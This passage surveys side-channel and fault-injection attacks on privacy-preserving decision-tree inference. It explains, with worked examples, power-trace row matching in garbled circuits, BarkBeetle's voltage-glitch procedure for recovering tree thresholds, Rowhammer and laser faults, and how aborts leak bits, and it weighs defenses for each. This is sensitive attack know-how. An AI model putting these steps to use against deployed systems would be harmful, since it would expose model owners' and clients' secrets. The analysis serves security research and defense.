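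None of these circuits evaluated a tree, but the amount of data is comparable. The iris tree's eight 16-bit thresholds total 128 bits. At 97% accuracy, about four bits would be wrong, and even one wrong bit can matter. Flipping the leading bit of 50 (110010 in binary), for example, gives 18. But the thresholds stay the same while the server garbles a new circuit for every query, so results from several queries can be combined. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over five queries would recover all 128 bits about 97% of the time. The vote would not correct errors that recur at the same gates.

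The attacker has to run code on the garbler's processor, preferably on the same core, for example as another customer of the same cloud provider. An ordinary client on the network can't do this. Hashemi and colleagues inserted the timer readings into the frameworks' own source code. Their experiments show that the times depend on the secret bits, but a real attacker would still have to time individual gates from outside the program.

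Even a fully successful attack on the comparison circuits would not reveal the whole tree, because those circuits contain the thresholds, while the topology enters in the path-evaluation phase. In the sublinear protocol of Tueno and colleagues, the server supplies a mask and the client supplies the masked threshold, so an attacker would need both to recover the threshold.

### Matching the power use of two machines

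Shen and Jin (2024), in *Reading It Like an Open Book*, found a more widespread weakness that does not depend on unequal running times. The garbler encrypts four rows for a two-input gate, and many programs process them in the order of the true input values (00, 01, 10, 11). The evaluator can decrypt only one row, and doing so repeats one of the garbler's four encryption operations with the same data.

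An attacker records the power consumption of both machines and looks for the garbler's operation whose power trace best matches the evaluator's. If the third operation matches best, the gate's inputs were 1 and 0. The method works for every gate except XOR gates, which need no encrypted table under free-XOR. It can therefore expose the client's features and the comparison outcomes as well as the thresholds.

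| Framework | Secret-dependent branches found | Attacked with Goblin | Secret-dependent order of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustGarble | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| TinyGarble | 4 or 7, depending on the optimization | Yes | Yes |
| Obliv-C | 4 | Yes | Yes, in its more common garbling function |
| EMP-toolkit | 0 | No | Yes |
| ABY | 0 | No | Yes |
| ABY3 and MOTION | Not examined | No | Yes |

Shen and Jin identified the correct row every time on small ARM processors, even when the two parties used different processor models. They were right for 79.58% of gates on two programmable chips (FPGAs) with built-in sensors, a setup meant to resemble a shared cloud accelerator. In these tests, they measured encryptions of random keys and assumed the attacker could line up the recordings gate by gate. They did not run a complete protocol, for a decision tree or anything else.

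A client who wants the tree can easily make one of the two recordings the attack needs, because it can measure its own device. The other recording, of the server's power consumption, may be hard to get because the server and client are usually in different places. The garbler can defend against the attack with almost no extra work by processing the rows in random order. One function in Obliv-C already does this, using random bits that the protocol generates anyway.

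Shen and Jin also describe an earlier power attack by Levi and Hazay that recovers R itself, though not from implementations that use the popular frameworks' encryption method. A client that knew R could turn each of its keys into the other key for the same wire. It could then run one garbled tree on any number of inputs, so a limit on queries would no longer protect the tree.

### Homomorphic libraries: the client's message and the server's constants

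The best-known attack on a homomorphic library is RevEAL (2022), which Quijano and colleagues cite. It targets the message that Microsoft's SEAL library is encrypting, not the tree. The program's branches reveal the signs of the noise values that hide the message, and the power consumption narrows down their sizes. A single recording cuts the search for the message from 2^128 steps to about 2^4.4, or roughly 21. The test used SEAL version 3.2 on a simple processor built in an FPGA.

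In the classic arrangement, an attacker would have to measure the client's device and would obtain the client's features. The tree would be at risk only if its owner encrypted it for outside servers using a library with the same weakness. Compiling SEAL at the highest optimization level removes earlier leaks of this kind, but others remain in a key-generation step.

The server uses its secrets later, during evaluation. In *Level Up*, for example, the server multiplies a polynomial by X^(−y), where y is the threshold. A simple program would move every coefficient y places, and anyone who could watch the memory addresses would see how far they moved. With eight coefficients to a cache line, this could reveal the threshold to within about eight places, or 8 of the 11 bits of an 11-bit threshold. A program that prepares the whole multiplier in advance can use the same addresses for every threshold.

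In protocols with additive encryption, the random numbers that blind the reply need as much protection as the thresholds. In the path-cost method, the server sends the client r × cost and r′ × cost + value for every leaf. With Paillier encryption, a common additive scheme, the server raises a ciphertext to the power r to multiply the encrypted number by r. The textbook method goes through the binary digits of r, squaring at each step and doing an extra multiplication for each 1. Someone who can tell the squarings from the multiplications by their timing or power consumption can read r.

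Suppose the input is (70, 25), so leaf A has a cost of 2, and its value is again 7. With r = 5 and r′ = 3, the client decrypts 10 and 13. Normally these numbers would not reveal the leaf's cost or value. But if the client has also measured r and r′, it can divide 10 by 5 to get the cost, then subtract 3 × 2 from 13 to get the value. The same measurement at every leaf would reveal all the leaf values and path costs from one query. An exponentiation routine with a fixed sequence of operations would prevent this leak.

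These examples follow from how the schemes work. No published attack appears to have recovered a server's constants from a homomorphic evaluation on an ordinary processor or an accelerator. The closest evidence comes from unencrypted neural networks. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a network's weight from a few hundred recordings of the power used to multiply it by a known input. A client of a homomorphic service is in a similar position at the first multiplication by a secret constant, because the client knows the ciphertext it sent. But the arithmetic is different, and the client would need a way to measure the server's power use.

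### Trees on small devices

Researchers have recovered tree parameters from physical measurements, but only where the tree ran without cryptographic protection. Jap, Yli-Mäyry and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Side-Channel Based Model Extraction Attack on Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithm*, measured the electromagnetic field of an ARM Cortex-M3 chip running Bonsai, a tree model for devices with very little memory. Bonsai first compresses the input into a few numbers, and its nodes contribute to the prediction as well as choosing a branch. Jap and colleagues attacked each part separately and recovered the parameters of the compression, the branching functions and the node predictors, which are enough to rebuild the whole model.

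*Systematic Literature Review of EM-SCA Attacks on Encryption* (2024) reports a template attack that found one of the secret parameters. In a template attack, the attacker records a similar device while it processes known values, then looks for the closest match in recordings from the target. The attacker therefore needs a second device to practice on and a probe close to the target chip. This is realistic when the owner sells the tree inside a product, because the buyer can open the product. A PDTE server in a data center is much harder to reach.

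In *Exploiting Power Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in XGBoost Accelerator*, Xiao, Gajjar and colleagues (2025) used power measurements to infer the features of nodes in FAXID, an FPGA accelerator for boosted trees. The attack took about 367,000 tests on average. If each test required a separate query, a limit of 100 queries a day would make the attack take ten years. TrEEStealer used branch history to copy its largest tree with 20,632 queries. Power measurements were therefore far less efficient here than branch history, although the two attacks used different models and hardware.

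An attacker can sometimes measure a chip's power use without physical access to it. In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues stole the weights of a neural network running on an FPGA, using a sensor built from the chip's own circuits. The sensor detects small changes in voltage by measuring how quickly a signal travels through the chip. On a cloud FPGA that several customers share, one customer could therefore measure another's computation. A private tree service that used a shared FPGA to speed up its cryptography would be exposed to the same kind of measurement.

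Ordinary processors also report their power consumption to software. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) reviews attacks that used these built-in meters to uncover the architecture and layer types of neural networks. The reviewed attacks that recovered individual weights used physical probes or sensors on the chip.

Quijano and colleagues expect containers, which package a program separately from the rest of the system, to make power attacks on their level-sites harder. They reason that a container does not change after it is created, so an attacker would struggle to install measurement software in it. This does not protect against a meter outside the container, such as one the cloud operator controls. Their other suggestion, to spread the levels over several cloud providers, protects better because no single operator could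 measure the whole evaluation.

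## Injected faults

An attacker who can reach a chip's power supply can disturb the chip as well as measure it. A very short drop in voltage can make a processor take the wrong branch and then continue normally. In fault injection, the attacker causes such errors on purpose and compares the faulty answers with correct ones. BarkBeetle, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2025, was the first attack to extract a decision tree this way. It targets an unencrypted tree on a small device. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar faults could expose trees protected by homomorphic encryption, secret sharing or an enclave, but they did not test this.

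### Forcing one comparison

The attacker sends queries and, during some of them, forces one node to go left regardless of its test result. Suppose again that the toy tree's features are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and its leaves give three different answers. The attacker starts with (0, 0), which gives A.

1. The input (100, 0) gives C, so some node on the path tests x1. The attacker repeats the query and forces the first node left. The answer returns to A, so the first node tests x1.
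2. The input (0, 100) gives B. Forcing the first node left changes nothing, because this input goes left there anyway. Forcing the second node left brings back A, so the second node tests x2.
3. Ordinary binary searches, without faults, find the thresholds 50 and 20.

The three-node tree that gives the same answers would react differently because its root tests x2. For the input (100, 0), the attacker would have to force the second node to get A.

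### Repeated features

A path that tests the same feature several times takes more work. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 10 and part of a tree looks like this:

```
x < 9 ?
  yes: x < 6 ?
         yes: x < 3 ?
                yes: leaf P
                no:  leaf Q
         no:  leaf R
  no:  leaf S
```

Ordinary queries show that the answer changes at 3, 6 and 9, but not which test comes first. A tree with x < 3 at the root and the other two tests below it could give the same answers. BarkBeetle finds the order by working from the leaf up to the root.

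| Node forced left | Inputs | Answers | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search from 0 to 10 | P up to 2, then Q | The lowest threshold is 3 |
| Third | x = 3 | P instead of Q | The third node tests x < 3 |
| Third | Search from 3 to 10 | P up to 5, then R | The next threshold is 6 |
| Second | x = 6 | Q instead of R | The second node tests x < 6 |
| Second | Search from 6 to 10 | Q up to 8, then S | The last threshold is 9 |
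| First | x = 9 | R instead of S | The root tests x < 9 |

Without the fault in the third row, the answer would change at 3, before x reached 6. The forced turn disables the test at 3. The attacker has to force at most one node at a time, because each search starts at the last threshold found, and the tests further down no longer change their outcome.

In the right half of the tree, the attacker starts from the largest values and forces right turns instead. To explore a new path, the attacker moves one feature just past a known threshold and reuses what it has learned about the nodes that both paths share.

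### How many queries it takes

In the worst case, the number of queries grows as

l × n × (2h + log₂(b/ε)),

where h is the depth, l is again the number of leaves and the other symbols are those of the path-finding formula. Path-finding grows with l² instead of l, so BarkBeetle's advantage should increase with the size of the tree. Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks on five trees and simulated the faults in software.

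| Tree | Leaves | Depth | Path-finding queries | BarkBeetle queries | Of these, with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9 | 5 | 169 | 164 | 45 |
| Diabetes | 11 | 5 | 256 | 248 | 29 |
| Medical charges | 50 | 10 | 2,541 | 1,718 | 311 |
| Bitcoin price | 147 | 11 | 11,460 | 4,092 | 831 |
| Appliances | 158 | 17 | 10,342 | 5,355 | 329 |

BarkBeetle saves almost no queries on the two smallest trees, although it also recovers the order of the nodes and any repeated features. TrEEStealer, which uses branch history, needed even fewer queries, with 55 for an iris tree of the same size and 4,090 for an appliances tree. However, the searches may have used different resolutions.

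Wang and colleagues also tested artificial trees, controlling the depth and the number of repeated features. Increasing the depth from 4 to 5 roughly doubled the number of queries, from 401 to 833, as expected when the number of leaves doubles. The first repeated feature on each path sharply increased the number of queries. Further repetitions required more faults but few extra queries, because each threshold the attacker finds narrows the search for the next.

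BarkBeetle does not work directly on boosted trees, because the client sees only the sum of their outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest studying how that sum changes when a fault hits one node. If the fault moves one tree from a leaf with value 4 to one with value 7, the sum rises by 3. But the attacker also has to vary the features to find thresholds, and each change can affect the paths through many trees.

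### A test on a real chip

Wang and colleagues then caused real faults on a board with an RP2350 microcontroller. The board ran the diabetes tree with 11 leaves while a tool briefly short-circuited the power supply. They forced all 29 turns the attack requires. This took 703 extra runs, or about 24 per forced turn, which together used about half a millisecond of processor time.

The experiment shows that a voltage glitch can force the turns. It does not show that the whole attack works on an unknown tree in a protected product, because the attack relies on three favorable conditions:

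- **Timing.** The attacker must know when the chip evaluates each node. Wang and colleagues assume that power or timing measurements can reveal this, and treat those measurements as a separate problem.
- **Distinguishable leaves.** If two leaves share a label, the attacker needs another way to tell them apart, such as the length of their paths. This was enough for the iris and diabetes trees. If the path lengths also match, small timing differences between left and right turns might help, but the attack can miss some paths.
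- **No glitch detection.** The RP2350 can detect glitches, and Wang and colleagues switched this protection off.

A real attacker would also have trouble recognizing failure. If a glitch leaves the answer unchanged, either the glitch missed or the node was going left anyway. If one attempt in 25 works, at random, there is a 36% chance that 25 attempts will all miss, so even 25 unchanged answers wouldn't prove that the node was going left. Practicing on a similar tree would help the attacker find the right moment and strength for the glitch, but an attacker who doesn't know the tree has to guess what a similar one looks like.

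### Causing the fault and reading the answer

The attacker in BarkBeetle holds the device, so the same person can cause faults and read the answers. In private inference, these abilities often belong to different people.

| Where the tree runs | Who can disturb the computation | Who reads the answer | Who could do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the owner's server | Someone with access to that machine | The client | A client whose own programs run on the same machine |
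| Encrypted on an outside server | The operator | The client | An operator who is also a client |
| Shared between several servers | Each operator, on its own server | The client | An operator who is also a client |
| In an enclave | The host | The client | A host that sends its own queries |
| On a device sold to the client | The client | The client | The client |

An operator who controls the software doesn't need a voltage glitch, because they can change the program directly and much more precisely. Faults therefore matter most when the attacker can reach the hardware but cannot alter the program. An enclave host is in this position, since attestation would reveal altered code.

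A client who shares a machine with the owner's server might use Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. Wang and colleagues cite an average of about 200 seconds per round on older memory. At that rate, 831 faults for the Bitcoin tree would take about 46 hours if each needed a new round, and newer memory may take considerably longer. The attacker would also have to get the tree into a vulnerable part of the memory.

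An attacker who can do both still needs the fault to have a useful effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this for private decision trees, so the effects on each kind of scheme must be inferred from how it works and from tests on other computations.

### Faults in encrypted numbers

Most homomorphic schemes for trees have no branch for a fault to redirect, so a fault can only corrupt a number. Rajagede and Solihin (2025), in *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults*, flipped single memory bits during additions, multiplications and rotations in the CKKS and BGV schemes. Every flip gave a wrong result. After a flip, a house-price model's typical error stayed in the tens of thousands of dollars in the unencrypted version but rose to nearly a trillion dollars in the encrypted version.

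Mu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*, flipped bits in the running program instead of in stored data. About 22% of the flips corrupted the result without visible sign, and in those cases almost every number packed into the ciphertext was wrong. *When and Where Faults Matter* (2026) found that timing also matters. CKKS multiplication uses each half of a ciphertext twice. A flip that reaches only one of these uses corrupts the result, while some flips that reach both have no effect.

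These results suggest that a fault in a ciphertext would usually produce nonsense instead of the value of a neighboring leaf, so BarkBeetle's method would fail. None of these tests covered TFHE, which might behave differently.

But a nonsensical reply can still contain information for a client who holds the decryption key. In the earlier simplified example of noise, the reply before rounding was 7 × 3 + 4 × 1,001 + 9 × 2 = 4,043. The three products belong to leaves A, B and C, and the input reaches B. Suppose a fault adds 16,384 to the 3. The reply becomes 118,731, an increase of 114,688. Dividing the increase by 16,384 gives 7, the value of leaf A.

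In a real scheme, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, one flip can spread over thousands of coefficients, and the attacker may not know which bit flipped. The example shows only that a corrupted answer can still leak information.

### Faults in readable thresholds

In the classic arrangement, the server holds the thresholds as ordinary numbers before it prepares them for the encrypted computation. A fault at that stage would do less damage to the calculation and could be more useful to the attacker. The second node's threshold of 20 is 010100 in binary. If the leading digit flips, the threshold becomes 110100, or 52. The server then correctly evaluates a slightly different tree, and a client who submits (30, 25) gets A instead of B.

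For every x2 from 20 to 51, this has the same effect as forcing the second node left. The altered threshold also stays in memory, so the attacker would not need to know when the server evaluates the node. The attacker would still need to know where the server stores the threshold.

An attacker may have only a short time to alter the original thresholds. Before using a threshold, a CKKS or BGV server encodes it as a long, unencrypted polynomial. *Understanding the Error Sensitivity of Privacy-Aware Computing* (2025) found that in CKKS, flipping a bit in such a polynomial has much the same effect as flipping a bit in one half of a ciphertext. Rajagede and Solihin likewise got a wrong result from every flip in an encoded number. A server that encodes the tree once and erases the original thresholds would therefore be harder to attack this way.

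In garbled circuits, a fault's effect also depends on what it changes. For each binary digit of a threshold, the server sends the client one of two keys. If a fault changes the digit before the server picks the key, the client receives a valid circuit with the wrong threshold. If the fault changes the key itself, the client cannot decrypt the next gate.

Faults in the server's random numbers could be more damaging than either. A glitch that made the server skip the blinding of path costs would give the client clues to the depth of the leaves, and one that made Wu and colleagues' server reuse its old coin tosses would let the client map the tree. The security proofs do not rule out such attacks, because the proofs assume that the server follows the protocol.

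### A laser attack on a garbled neural network

In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues describe what they call the first fault attack on inference with garbled circuits. The target is a neural network that the client evaluates on a device it holds. The client sets every input to 0, so each weight w is normally multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the output. A laser then flips one bit of an instruction, which turns an AND into an XOR. Since w AND 0 is 0 but w XOR 0 is w, the output now reveals the weight.

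The attack starts at the last layer and works backward. In the earlier layers, it needs extra faults to stop the network from replacing negative numbers with 0. For a network with 100,480 weights, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the attack would take one query per weight and 200,832 faults. They simulated the attack on a small network. They also used a laser to change an instruction in the last layer of a network running on an FPGA, and the chip produced the expected faulty value.

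In theory, there is reason to doubt that this result applies to garbled circuits in general. A client can do any calculation with the keys and encrypted gates it receives, including running the wrong instruction on them. If a simulator can forge all of that material from the answer alone, as the security proof requires, the material contains no further information about the weights. A fault that affects only the client's side should therefore gain the client nothing. The reported result may depend on how the garbled processor in the experiment handles its keys, so it is weak evidence of a danger to trees. This argument does not cover faults in the server's garbling, because the proof assumes that the server garbles correctly.

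Hashemi and colleagues point out that cut-and-choose, a common protection against dishonest parties, would not stop their attack. In this method, the server sends many garbled circuits and the client opens some of them to check that they were built correctly. This check does not protect the server from a dishonest client. Hashemi and colleagues suggest hiding the function as well as the data, so that the client does not know which instruction to target with a fault, or using commitments that invalidate every result after a fault. Both would add a lot of computation or communication.

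### Faults in one server's share

Secret sharing can turn a small error into a valid but different tree. In an earlier example, two servers held the root's threshold of 50 as 83 and 67, which add up to 50 modulo 100. In binary, 83 is 1010011. If the digit worth 16 flips, that share becomes 67 and the threshold becomes 34. A client who submits (40, 25) then gets C instead of B.

Wang and colleagues had in mind a related case, where a fault makes function secret sharing fetch the wrong array entry. Whether that entry is a usable node depends on where the fault strikes. In the simplified version of FSSTree, two parties shift their strings by two places and get 01010 and 01011, which differ only at position 4, where leaf C is stored. If a fault made the second party shift by only one place, its string would be 10110. The strings would then differ at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the parties would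 fetch a meaningless mixture of those three entries. If a fault instead gave both parties the same wrong distance, they would fetch a genuine entry.

To the other parties, a faulty server is much like a dishonest one, so a protocol that tolerates one malicious server should also tolerate one faulty server. FSSTree's authenticated copies, for example, would expose the altered entry. But Li and Zhang report that the earlier outsourced tree protocols in their comparison assume semi-honest servers. Without a check like PVODTE's, nobody would notice a wrong share. Even a proof that covers one malicious server may be insufficient, because the attacker combines a faulty server with a dishonest client.

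### Faults in an enclave

An enclave most closely resembles BarkBeetle's original target. The tree runs unencrypted, so a fault that forces it onto a different branch leads to another genuine leaf, and a host that sends its own queries can read the answer. The host may not need special equipment, since earlier attacks on SGX caused errors inside enclaves by using software to lower the processor's voltage.

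A host would gain little from injecting faults into ordinary tree code, because TrEEStealer can read the turns without them. Data-oblivious code hides the turns but still has to calculate the outcome of each test. For the input (70, 25), the oblivious program normally keeps the dummy on the second level. If a fault reversed the outcome at the root, the masks would keep the real node instead, and the program would return B. Oblivious code also runs each test at the same moment for every input, which would make the fault easier to time. Hiding the branch history might therefore not protect against faults, and might even help the attacker.

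Rowhammer would be less useful against an enclave, because a flipped bit in encrypted memory typically scrambles the block when the processor decrypts it, instead of changing a single bit.

### Detecting a fault

Chips can monitor their voltage and clock and reset themselves when something looks wrong. Software can evaluate the tree twice and compare the results. If a glitch works once in 25 attempts, disturbing both runs in the same way would work about once in 625, assuming the attempts are independent. Forcing 29 turns would then take about 18,000 attempts instead of roughly 730, though a well-tuned attack would need fewer.

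Homomorphic evaluation is slow, so repeating it adds much more time than evaluating an unencrypted tree twice. Mu and colleagues found that repeating every operation reduced silent corruption from about 20% of faults to less than 0.1% and roughly doubled the running time. Checksums, which test whether each operation's output is consistent with its input, worked almost as well and added 13% to 16% to the running time.

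Neither method helps if a threshold changes before the evaluation begins, because both runs would use the same wrong number. A separate checksum on the stored tree would detect the change. Error-correcting memory can also repair one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detect two, but three at once may go unnoticed. Rajagede and Solihin propose also checking that the numbers in a ciphertext stay below a known limit, which takes almost no time. Any number above the limit must be an error. However, both Rajagede and Solihin and Mu and colleagues studied accidental faults, and an attacker can look for faults that a particular test misses.

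Some checks protect the client but not the tree. PVODTE's check, for example, lets the client detect whether a server has altered the answer, but a client who caused the fault wants the altered answer. To protect the tree, the servers have to check the computation before they reply.

Similar checks for homomorphic encryption can fail against a dishonest server. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, broke a scheme that mixes test values with copies of the client's message. For example, the client encrypts (v1, m, m, v2), already knowing the correct results for v1 and v2. The server can work out under encryption which entries are equal and change only those, so its forgery always passes. In another scheme, meant to offer 80-bit security, a forgery succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. These attacks require deliberate calculation, so the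 schemes could still detect accidental faults.

### What an abort reveals

A server that detects a fault often stops without answering. The client can see that it stopped, which can reveal something about the tree.

Suppose an enclave evaluates the toy tree twice and aborts if the two runs reach different leaves. The attacker can reliably force the root to go left in one run. If x1 is 30, the root goes left anyway, so the runs agree and the client gets an answer. If x1 is 70, the runs disagree and the enclave aborts. The attacker can therefore find the threshold of 50 by binary search on x1, even if all the leaves have the same label. The defense would remove one of BarkBeetle's main limitations.

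The abort adds one possible outcome to each query. With three classes, a query could then reveal up to 2 bits instead of 1.6. For a tree with eight decision nodes and 151 unknown bits, the minimum number of queries would fall from 96 to 76.

Stored thresholds can leak in a similar way. A memory cell vulnerable to Rowhammer often flips in only one direction, for example from 1 to 0. If the server aborts when a checksum fails, an abort shows that the bit was 1, and a normal answer suggests that it was 0. Attacking the six bits of 50 one at a time would produce abort, abort, answer, answer, abort, answer, which corresponds to 110010.

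If a fault always changes the digit, the server aborts whatever the threshold was, so the abort reveals nothing about the threshold. Aborts are similarly uninformative for a homomorphic ciphertext if practically every bit flip ruins the result. If the tree is split between servers, an attack on one server's memory reveals only digits of a random-looking share.

In homomorphic encryption, clients have already exposed their own secrets by reacting to errors. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious server slightly alters ciphertexts and the client reports which ones fail to decrypt correctly. Using these reports and timing information, the attack recovered complete secret keys after 7,565 client queries for the FHEW library and 19,838 for TFHE. If the owner had encrypted a tree under the same key, the server could then have read the tree.

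A server could avoid aborting by repeating the calculation until two runs agree, but the client could learn the same thing from the extra time. Running the tree three times and returning the majority answer avoids both signals, as long as the attacker disturbs only one run. The added computation is manageable for an unencrypted tree in an enclave or on a microcontroller, but Rajagede and Solihin consider it prohibitive for homomorphic encryption. Allowing each client only a few aborts takes less computation. An attack that requires dozens of successful faults would soon exceed that limit, unless the client could open new accounts.
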